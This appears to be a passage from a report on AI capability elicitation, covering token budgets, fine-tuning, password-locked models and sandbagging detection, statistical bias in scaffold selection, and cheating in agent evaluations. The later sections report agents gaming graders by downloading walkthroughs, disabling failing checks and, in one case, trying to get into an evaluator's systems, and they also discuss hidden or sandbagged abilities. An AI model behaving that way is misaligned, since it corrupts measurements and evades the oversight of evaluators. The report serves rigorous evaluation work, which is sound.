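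Scores on SWE-Bench Pro reportedly did not fall, because models that found a correct solution kept it. This result can only apply to the last submission, since the first scored about 13 points below the best even without feedback. In a small pilot, having a model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss in score on some benchmarks.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The researchers also calculated what would happen if they split each benchmark's largest budget among ten runs. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short runs began to beat one long run.

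| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam need only a written answer, so a short run loses little. On the other three, an agent first has to explore files or run experiments, so a fresh start is useful only once each run has enough tokens to finish that work. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting their tokens across several runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on FrontierMath.

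The gain on HealthBench may be too high. The researchers compared its grader, the older model GPT-4o-mini, with two stronger models and found large errors in both directions, which they argue cancel out on average. But pass@10 needs only one passing answer in ten, so one overrated answer can turn a failure into a success, while an underrated answer often changes nothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain the gain there.

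Very long runs eventually become less productive than fresh starts. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, where a program scores each solution on a continuous scale. They compared progress within a run to the gain expected from making more independent attempts. If all attempts are equally likely to be the best, the best of ten will beat one further attempt ten times out of eleven, so the expected benefit of ten times as many attempts is known in advance. At first, several agents improved faster than that within a single run. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster, and later they fell behind.

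On one shape-packing problem, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens in several ways, and three sessions did best. Their ratings imply that the best result of the three would beat one long session about 82% of the time and the best of ten short sessions about 89% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to an approach, which then becomes increasingly hard to abandon. A ceiling test with a large budget should therefore include a few long runs as well as many short ones.

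### Cyber tasks and the cost of a low cap

Some of the strongest evidence that ordinary token budgets are too small comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran separately. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of the same size cost more than the last. Even so, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

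*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% in larger simulated attacks when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau. The operator needed no technical skill to get these gains.

A smooth average curve can hide sudden changes on individual tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that when an agent solves a task in a long run, the number of tokens it needs falls within a fairly narrow range. Below that range it almost always fails, and above it more tokens add little. The average rises steadily because different tasks have different ranges. Parallel attempts work differently because each one adds another chance of success on the same task.

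Tasks that take people longer usually need more tokens. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag exercises, and plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one against the time a skilled person would need. Doubling the human time raised the tokens needed by roughly 60–100%, depending on the set of tasks. A fixed token cap therefore leaves short tasks unaffected and cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, though an earlier paper put it at 14. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

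This effect can distort time horizons. AISI estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on capture-the-flag exercises at about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. With the same increase, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half.

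A token cap can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose agents need 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and the cap is 4 million. Without the cap, an old model can handle two-hour tasks and a new one eight-hour tasks. With it, the old model still reaches two hours but the new one reaches only four, so a fourfold improvement looks like a twofold one. Expressing such a difference as months of progress, or predicting a curve beyond the largest budget tested, requires further assumptions.

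The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task described there. According to the same report, the newest models succeeded so often without the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The later estimate uses a statistical method that can produce a figure even when a model passes nearly every task, but longer tasks would give a better estimate.

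AISI kept the cap because it was tracking progress over time, and a fixed, low budget made successive models comparable. Under this cap, the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do, so it is not suited to measuring their maximum capability.

### When extra attempts give a fair picture

Pass@k and oracle feedback imitate something a user could really do when the user can check whether each attempt worked. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent ten times and keep the one attempt that passes. A mathematician can do the same with a program that checks formal proofs, and an attacker can test exploits on a private copy of the target. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where such checks already exist and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

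Splitting the budget among ten runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmarks where an ordinary user would find it hardest to pick out the right answer. Someone asking for medical advice, for example, can't tell which of ten answers is correct. For such a user, a fairer score would count only the final submission, or the answer that a model or a vote selects without access to the answer key.

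A user may also be unable to retry, because an agent that sends an email or deletes a file changes the conditions for the next attempt. *UpBench* (2025), a test built from real freelance jobs, recommends setting *k* to the number of retries that actual use would allow.

Even when a user can retry, extra attempts can raise scores for reasons other than skill. On a question with four options, an agent with oracle feedback can find the answer in at most four submissions without knowing the subject. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. More attempts also give a grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, ten wrong attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success.

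Readers often can't tell which rules produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards covering their seven benchmarks. 42 omitted the token limit, 34 omitted the number of runs per task, and 28 omitted the number of submissions an agent could make. Two scores from such sources could differ by ten points or more because of these rules alone.

For a ceiling test, the number of attempts should depend on the actor's money and time. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At very small token budgets this cost is high because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests finding the budget that minimizes this cost, which would also be a sensible choice for an actor with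 limited money. But an actor who badly wants a particular result may keep paying beyond that point. If a run costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, the cost per success is $200, which is too much for a casual user but very little for a criminal with a valuable target.

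## Fine-tuning a model for the task

When better prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets stop raising a score, an evaluator can still fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks. Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A model that does a task badly however the evaluator words the request may do it well after a little training. Developers also get large gains this way. For example, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 considerably raised its scores on METR's agent tasks.

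### Training on examples or on rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the good answer. The evaluator needs permission to train the model on their own data and a source of good answers, such as an expert, an answer key or a stronger model.

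Reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks and a grader, but no model answers. A common version works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on the code.
3. The training program makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
4. The cycle repeats with new tasks.

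This version uses only the differences between attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the computing is wasted.

RL also tends to need more access than supervised fine-tuning, because the evaluator's grader has to score the model's answers during training. An evaluator who can only submit examples can instead use expert iteration, which means sampling many answers, fine-tuning on those the grader accepts, and repeating.

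### Tests with a known answer

If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the model may lack it or the training may have been poor. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, separated these explanations by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the strong answers without the password, knowing from the model's score with the password how much there was to recover.

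For programming, the researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate Pythia-1B, a far weaker model, whenever the password was missing. They split 3,837 problems into separate sets for locking the model, recovering the ability and scoring the result. They did the same for mathematics, for explaining bugs in code and for the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password, though results on MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked helped much less.

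The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and often mistaken model, the locked models surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed well below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for testing the strongest models, because there may be no demonstrations as good as the answers the model could give. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers, and that a low score from such a test is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

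They also tried recovering the abilities through reinforcement learning (RL), using a grader and no good demonstrations. They ran 50 rounds of expert iteration, sampling 640 answers in each round and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and at explaining bugs, provided the locked model's answers were right often enough. In mathematics, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, and its answers were so poor that training found few correct ones to reinforce. Models locked to produce random tokens did not recover at all. Adding some demonstrations of middling quality before RL often led to high scores with fewer samples, so imperfect examples can still be useful to an evaluator.

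*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden ability harder to reach. It used both ordinary password-locking and a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on the locked task instead of only training it to give worse answers. Prompting recovered the multiple-choice ability of both kinds of model, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's programming ability. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on multiple choice. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper still recommends fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the access to do it.

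A later experiment had more success with the model's internal activity. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. They gave four models 400 MMLU questions twice, once asking for correct answers and once giving them an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded the activity of the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, and looked for the heads that had lost the most connections to their usual group. In all four models, switching those heads off recovered more of the suppressed score than switching off random sets of the same size did on average. Accuracy when the models were asked for correct answers fell by at most 1.25 points.

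The method finds the right heads by comparing sandbagging with honest behaviour. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding an ability on its own initiative has no run they know to be honest, so they may not be able to make this comparison. The main results also come from multiple-choice questions, where *The Elicitation Game* found that prompting alone could work.

### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

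A password is a much simpler obstacle than most that could hide an ability in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a locked model can follow one rule (check for the password), while a naturally hidden ability may depend on the context in complicated ways. They also note that they trained the model to excel at the task before locking it, which probably made the skill easier to recover, and that their weak models had learned to imitate strong answers, however badly, so RL had some successes to start from.

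All these differences make the planted abilities easier to recover. Fine-tuning might also have been undoing only a superficial change, because the researchers had used fine-tuning to lock the models. To check, they trained small models from scratch on a toy task of chaining simple functions on digits, with the password rule present from the beginning. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many examples.

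Some natural cases may also be easier, because nobody has trained the model to hide the skill and the evaluator may not have found a good way to ask for it. The experiments are therefore best read as a minimum standard for the method. An elicitation team that can't unlock a password-locked model shouldn't rely on its own negative results, but unlocking one doesn't show that the team would find everything.

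### How little training it can take

If fine-tuning on a few examples unlocks an ability, the examples can hardly have taught it from nothing. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits how many of the model's parameters training may change, rather than how many examples it uses. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If a model scored 30% before training and 70% after full fine-tuning, training 100 parameters or fewer would raise its score to 50% in the best cases.

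At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is far too little to store a new subject, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. Part of the gain may also come from answer format rather than knowledge. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and it can lose marks because it never states its answer in the form the grader expects. A few hundred bytes could be enough to fix that.

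Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Before training on each example, they record the loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how far each of these losses exceeds the final model's average loss on new test examples:

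EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final test loss)

Two hypothetical models train on the same 1,000 questions. Both start by giving the right answer a probability of 25%, a loss of 2 bits, and finish at 87%, a loss of 0.2 bits. The first reaches its final level after five questions, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, with an average excess loss of 0.9 bits, so its EDL is 900 bits. Although their scores before and after training are identical, the first model probably already had the ability, while the second had to learn it.

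*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several model families on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only one example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

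EDL depends on the training settings and on the order of the examples, so an evaluator has to keep both the same when comparing models. Donoway and colleagues also use simple mathematical models to show that learning the answer format produces an early burst of improvement separate from any gain in ability. They explain that the difference between unlocking a latent ability and teaching a new one matters for safety, because somebody with little data and computing power could do the first, while the second takes more of both and the amount needed is easier to predict.

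### Does reinforcement learning reveal or teach?

The argument has been liveliest over reasoning models, which developers train by RL on mathematics and programming problems that a program can grade. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare such models with the versions they started from. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original versions overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

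For example, suppose a model solves each problem on 5% of attempts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises that rate to 90% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from 5% to 54%. With 128 attempts, the original model solves nearly every problem, while the fine-tuned model solves only 60% of them.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On 25 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of those questions, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that RL made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, did widen the range of problems a model could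 solve.

Nvidia's ProRL project reached a more optimistic conclusion. It ran RL for much longer, with measures to keep the model exploring, and reported gains on puzzles that the starting model handled poorly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, then tested ProRL's released models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts each. They compared which questions each model could solve at least once:

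| ProRL's second version against its starting model | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

Some of these gains and losses are noise, because rare successes come and go by chance. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and here the losses are more than three times as common. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts shown. The evidence supports ProRL's claim for a few kinds of task and Yue and colleagues' claim for most of the rest.

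Wu and colleagues also trained one model on the same mathematics data in two separate runs, one using reinforcement learning (RL) and the other supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the RL version scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the supervised version scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the supervised version scored higher, at 66.9% to the RL version's 55.2%.

The clearest case of RL adding a capability is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL did not help, as expected when every attempt fails. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete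 solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching 100%.

No successes in 12,800 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of around 0.02%, so the ability could still have been present all along. At that rate, only someone with an automatic checker and thousands of attempts per problem could use it. On separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, models trained by RL could handle harder versions and combine skills they had learned separately, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

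Two papers suggest that what RL adds depends on the stage and type of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This would fit a short period of discovery followed by a long period in which the model became more reliable. The paper also calls the knowledge from pretraining a rigid upper bound, but the pass@1024 curve can't establish that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to guide models on problems at or beyond the limit of what they could solve, then applied RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher brings in new information, so the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation.

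RL on problems a model sometimes solves mostly makes it solve them more reliably, and can make some rare solutions disappear. With partial credit or help from a teacher, RL can also teach the model to solve problems it almost never solved before. An evaluator running a ceiling test should therefore measure the model before and after fine-tuning, with many attempts each time. An attacker who can check answers automatically may do better with the original model, while one who gets a single try will want the trained one. A run of 128 failures is weak evidence about what someone able to train the model could achieve.

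### Controls for an evaluator

A ceiling test does not always show whether training revealed the ability or taught it. Crediting the ability to the original model requires controls. The most informative is to train on very few examples first, then on progressively more, and plot the score against the number of examples. A steep rise followed by a plateau suggests that the original model already had the ability.

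The evaluator can isolate the effect of the answer format by training another copy of the model on examples that have the right form but no useful knowledge, such as questions with shuffled answers. The evaluator should also leave whole types of task out of the training, not only individual questions. If training on web exploits improves the score on cryptography puzzles, the model probably didn't learn cryptography from the examples, though it may have learned general habits such as checking an answer before submitting it. A weaker model should also get exactly the same training. If it ends up with nearly the same score, both models probably learned the skill from the examples.

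| Invented scores | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 18% |
| After format-only training | 30% | 27% |
| After 8 examples | 62% | 29% |
| After 1,000 examples | 70% | 45% |
| After 1,000 examples, on a task type left out of training | 66% | 28% |

Here about 10 points of the strong model's gain come from the format. Another 32 points appear after eight training examples, which hardly help the weaker model, and the improvement carries over to a type of task left out of the training. The strong model therefore very probably had most of this ability before fine-tuning. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if the weaker model had also reached 68% after 1,000 examples.

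None of these controls is decisive, though they are most convincing when they agree. Stronger models also learn new things faster, so a gap between the two models can reflect speed of learning. In the bouncing-ball tasks, a skill that RL had strengthened carried over to related problems, so transfer doesn't prove that the ability was there from the start.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight models

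In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the company trained the larger model as an attacker might, to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

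The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Much of its improvement over the released version came from no longer refusing to answer and from using web browsing better. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

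In cybersecurity, training raised the score on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, neither the gpt-oss versions nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. The model had often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach, but rarely because it lacked specialist knowledge. It had already had extensive training in general skills like time management and tool use before release. Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several proposed actions, added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the pass@k curve that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per exercise.

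According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area, which contributed to the decision to release the weights. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It did not give those models the same training, which might have raised their scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple.

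One useful test of such studies, from Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, is whether the people doing the elicitation are more capable than the adversaries they stand in for. OpenAI probably passed this test in August 2025, when it used its own best training methods and staff. A developer that keeps its weights on secure servers can repeat the study as training methods improve, and respond if the result gets worse. OpenAI can still repeat the study on gpt-oss, but it can no longer respond because the weights are public.

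## Checking that a gain is real

Evaluators who rewrite the prompt, rebuild the scaffold or raise the token budget usually get a higher score. The agent may have become better at the tasks, but the evaluator may also have picked a lucky result, fitted the setup to these particular tasks, or given the agent a way to pass them without solving them.

### The luckiest of ten scaffolds

Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on 50 tasks, and every scaffold has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will be about 61%. If the evaluator reports an 11-point uplift over a 50% baseline, all of it is luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

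The 11-point figure depends on the ten errors being independent, which is unlikely when every scaffold attempts the same tasks. If the 50 tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which gives no scaffold an advantage over the others. Suppose every scaffold always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10. Luck then affects only those 10 tasks, and the top-scoring scaffold looks about 5 points better than it is.

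A fresh test set removes the bias, because the luck that made a scaffold win on the first 50 tasks doesn't carry over to new ones. On 50 new tasks, the winner will score 50% on average. A single test score still has a standard error of 7 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only once, because an evaluator who sees the test score and goes back to try an eleventh scaffold is using the test set as a second development set.

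When the scaffolds differ in true success rate, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for that part. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the independent errors have one of 7, the real share of the lead is 5² / (5² + 7²), or about a third. The highest-scoring of ten scaffolds would look 13 points better than the average scaffold but would actually be about 4 points better.

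Hu and Tang also measured the error in practice by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and a program scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. With 16 questions in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, scores in the 16-question runs rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On the separate questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

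Searching on a small set of questions didn't always produce worse instructions. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, did about as well with 16 questions as with 256, perhaps because scoring each candidate took less compute, so it could try many more. An evaluator can therefore search on a few tasks, as long as the reported score comes from different ones. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

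Public leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked all the entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that luck added 3 to 4 points to the top score on two benchmarks with 50 tasks, and 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks. The estimates cover only luck in the choice of tasks, so they don't show whether developers tuned a scaffold on the benchmark.

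Evaluators with few tasks may not want to set aside half of them for selection. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose freezing a shortlist of candidates once the search ends, then splitting a separate pool of tasks many times. In each split, one part of the pool is used to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and the other part is used to score the result. The scores are then averaged over the splits. Every task can be used for both weighting and scoring, but never to score weights it helped set.

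### Fitting the setup to the tasks

Tuning can also put answers into the setup. Suppose an evaluator reads some failed runs and adds a line to the prompt saying that dates in the files put the month first. The line fixes three tasks but doesn't help with any others. Tools can contain hints too. The evolved ALFWorld program, for example, includes a list of where to find 47 objects. An automatic search may also copy hints from scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. AHE, the search method that Wang and colleagues tested, normally includes a component that looks for such scaffolds, but they switched it off so that any gain had to come from the search itself.

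Testing on held-out tasks, which nobody uses during development, is the standard way to check that a gain is real. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that most of the agent benchmarks it reviewed had no suitable held-out set, and that seven had no held-out set at all and no stated plan to add one. How much the held-out tasks must differ from the development tasks depends on the claim. New bugs from the same software projects are enough to show that a scaffold can fix bugs in those projects, but a claim about software repair in general needs bugs from other projects.

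METR's guidelines list a development score far above the test score as a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. With 50 tasks in each set and scores near 50%, the gap has a standard error of 10 points, so a small gap means little. The test tasks may also simply be harder. Running the original scaffold on both sets separates difficulty from overfitting:

| Invented scores | Development set | Test set |
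|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 50% | 46% |
| Tuned scaffold | 70% | 52% |
| Uplift | 20 points | 6 points |

Most of this gain applies only to the development tasks. METR also suggests testing a version of the agent that is less fitted to the development set. If that version does better on the test set, the additional tuning has hurt performance.

Two other warning signs appear in results on individual tasks. An agent should pass nearly all the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, with a smooth decline between them. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may mean that a lucky guess can pass. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task are also suspicious. METR gives the example of an agent scoring 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale, which could result from ambiguous instructions or an environment that sometimes crashes.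 Before discarding a task as memorised, METR asks for specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution, and not just an unexpectedly high score.

### Answers found during the run

An agent can also pass a task in a way the evaluator never intended. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. It doesn't matter whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the measurement is wrong either way.

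Some agents found existing solutions instead of working them out. On Cybench, GPT-5 downloaded published walkthroughs and searched them for text in the format of the flag. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer versions of the code it had to repair, which already contained the fix. Others satisfied the grading program without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially formed request, but instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. o4-mini disabled a failing check in a program instead of fixing the bug that made it fail.

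These successes made up 0.3% of the Cybench runs, about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. All three figures are lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no guess was right.

The models in those runs are now old. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in a more recent analysis of its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and knows of no successful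 cheating in the published results.

Without that review, cheating can largely determine a result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the 50% time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

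Many elicitation methods make cheating easier. Web access, longer runs and extra attempts give an agent more chances to find a leaked answer or a flaw in the grader. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, one of them by cheating. With web access it passes 52, nine of them by cheating. The apparent uplift is 12 points, but honest successes rose by only four, from 39 to 43. An evaluator who checked for cheating only in the runs with web access would compare 43 with 40 and understate the gain by one point.

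### Reading the successes

Evaluators looking for false uplift have to read successful runs as well as failed ones. Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong in less than half of cases, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

CAISI uses other models to search transcripts for cheating. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving each reviewer model the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known tricks, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The tool averages the confidence ratings of several reviewers, and people check the successful cases it flags. The first reviewers flagged too much, such as any use of the internet, so CAISI narrowed the criteria after reading the results. Providing the intended solution helped considerably, because without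 it reviewers could mistake an unusual but honest approach for cheating.

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders check a gain too. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* requires a transcript of every successful run and gives a score of zero to runs that exploited a loophole, for example by finding the solution online.

A lenient grader can produce a false gain even if the agent does nothing improper. *Every Benchmark Is Broken* describes a programming benchmark whose public tests accept some incorrect solutions. Its designers had left out the contest site's own test cases, which people had strengthened by looking for inputs that break faulty programs. Tuning against such a grader favours setups whose wrong answers it accepts. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes running automatic prompt optimisation for months with another model as the judge. In one case,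 the system reported a 100% pass rate when its true capability was 68%, and agents had got perfect scores by reading stored answer keys. This is one engineer's account of his own systems, but it suggests a check that takes little work, which is to regrade a sample of passes by hand or with tests that neither the agent nor the optimiser has seen.

Rerunning only failed tasks can also bias the score substantially. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, rerunning its failures once raises its score from about 50% to about 75%. If only failed tasks have second runs in the log, the score may have this bias. The baseline should follow the same rerun policy as the new setup.

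### Comparing scaffolds on the same tasks

Two scaffolds that attempt the same tasks should be compared task by task. In this invented example, scaffold A solves 50 of 100 tasks and scaffold B solves 60:

| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 46 | 4 |
| A fails it | 14 | 36 |

Suppose scaffold B scores 10 points higher than scaffold A on the same 100 tasks. The two get the same result on 82 tasks, which give no evidence about which is better. Of the other 18, B alone solves 14 and A alone solves 4. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. The standard error of this paired comparison is 4 points. If the evaluator instead treated the scores as separate samples, the standard error would be 7 points, and a 10-point gain could easily be chance.

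Averaging several runs of each task reduces the standard error further. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a paired standard error of 4 points, which averaging cuts to 1–2 points.

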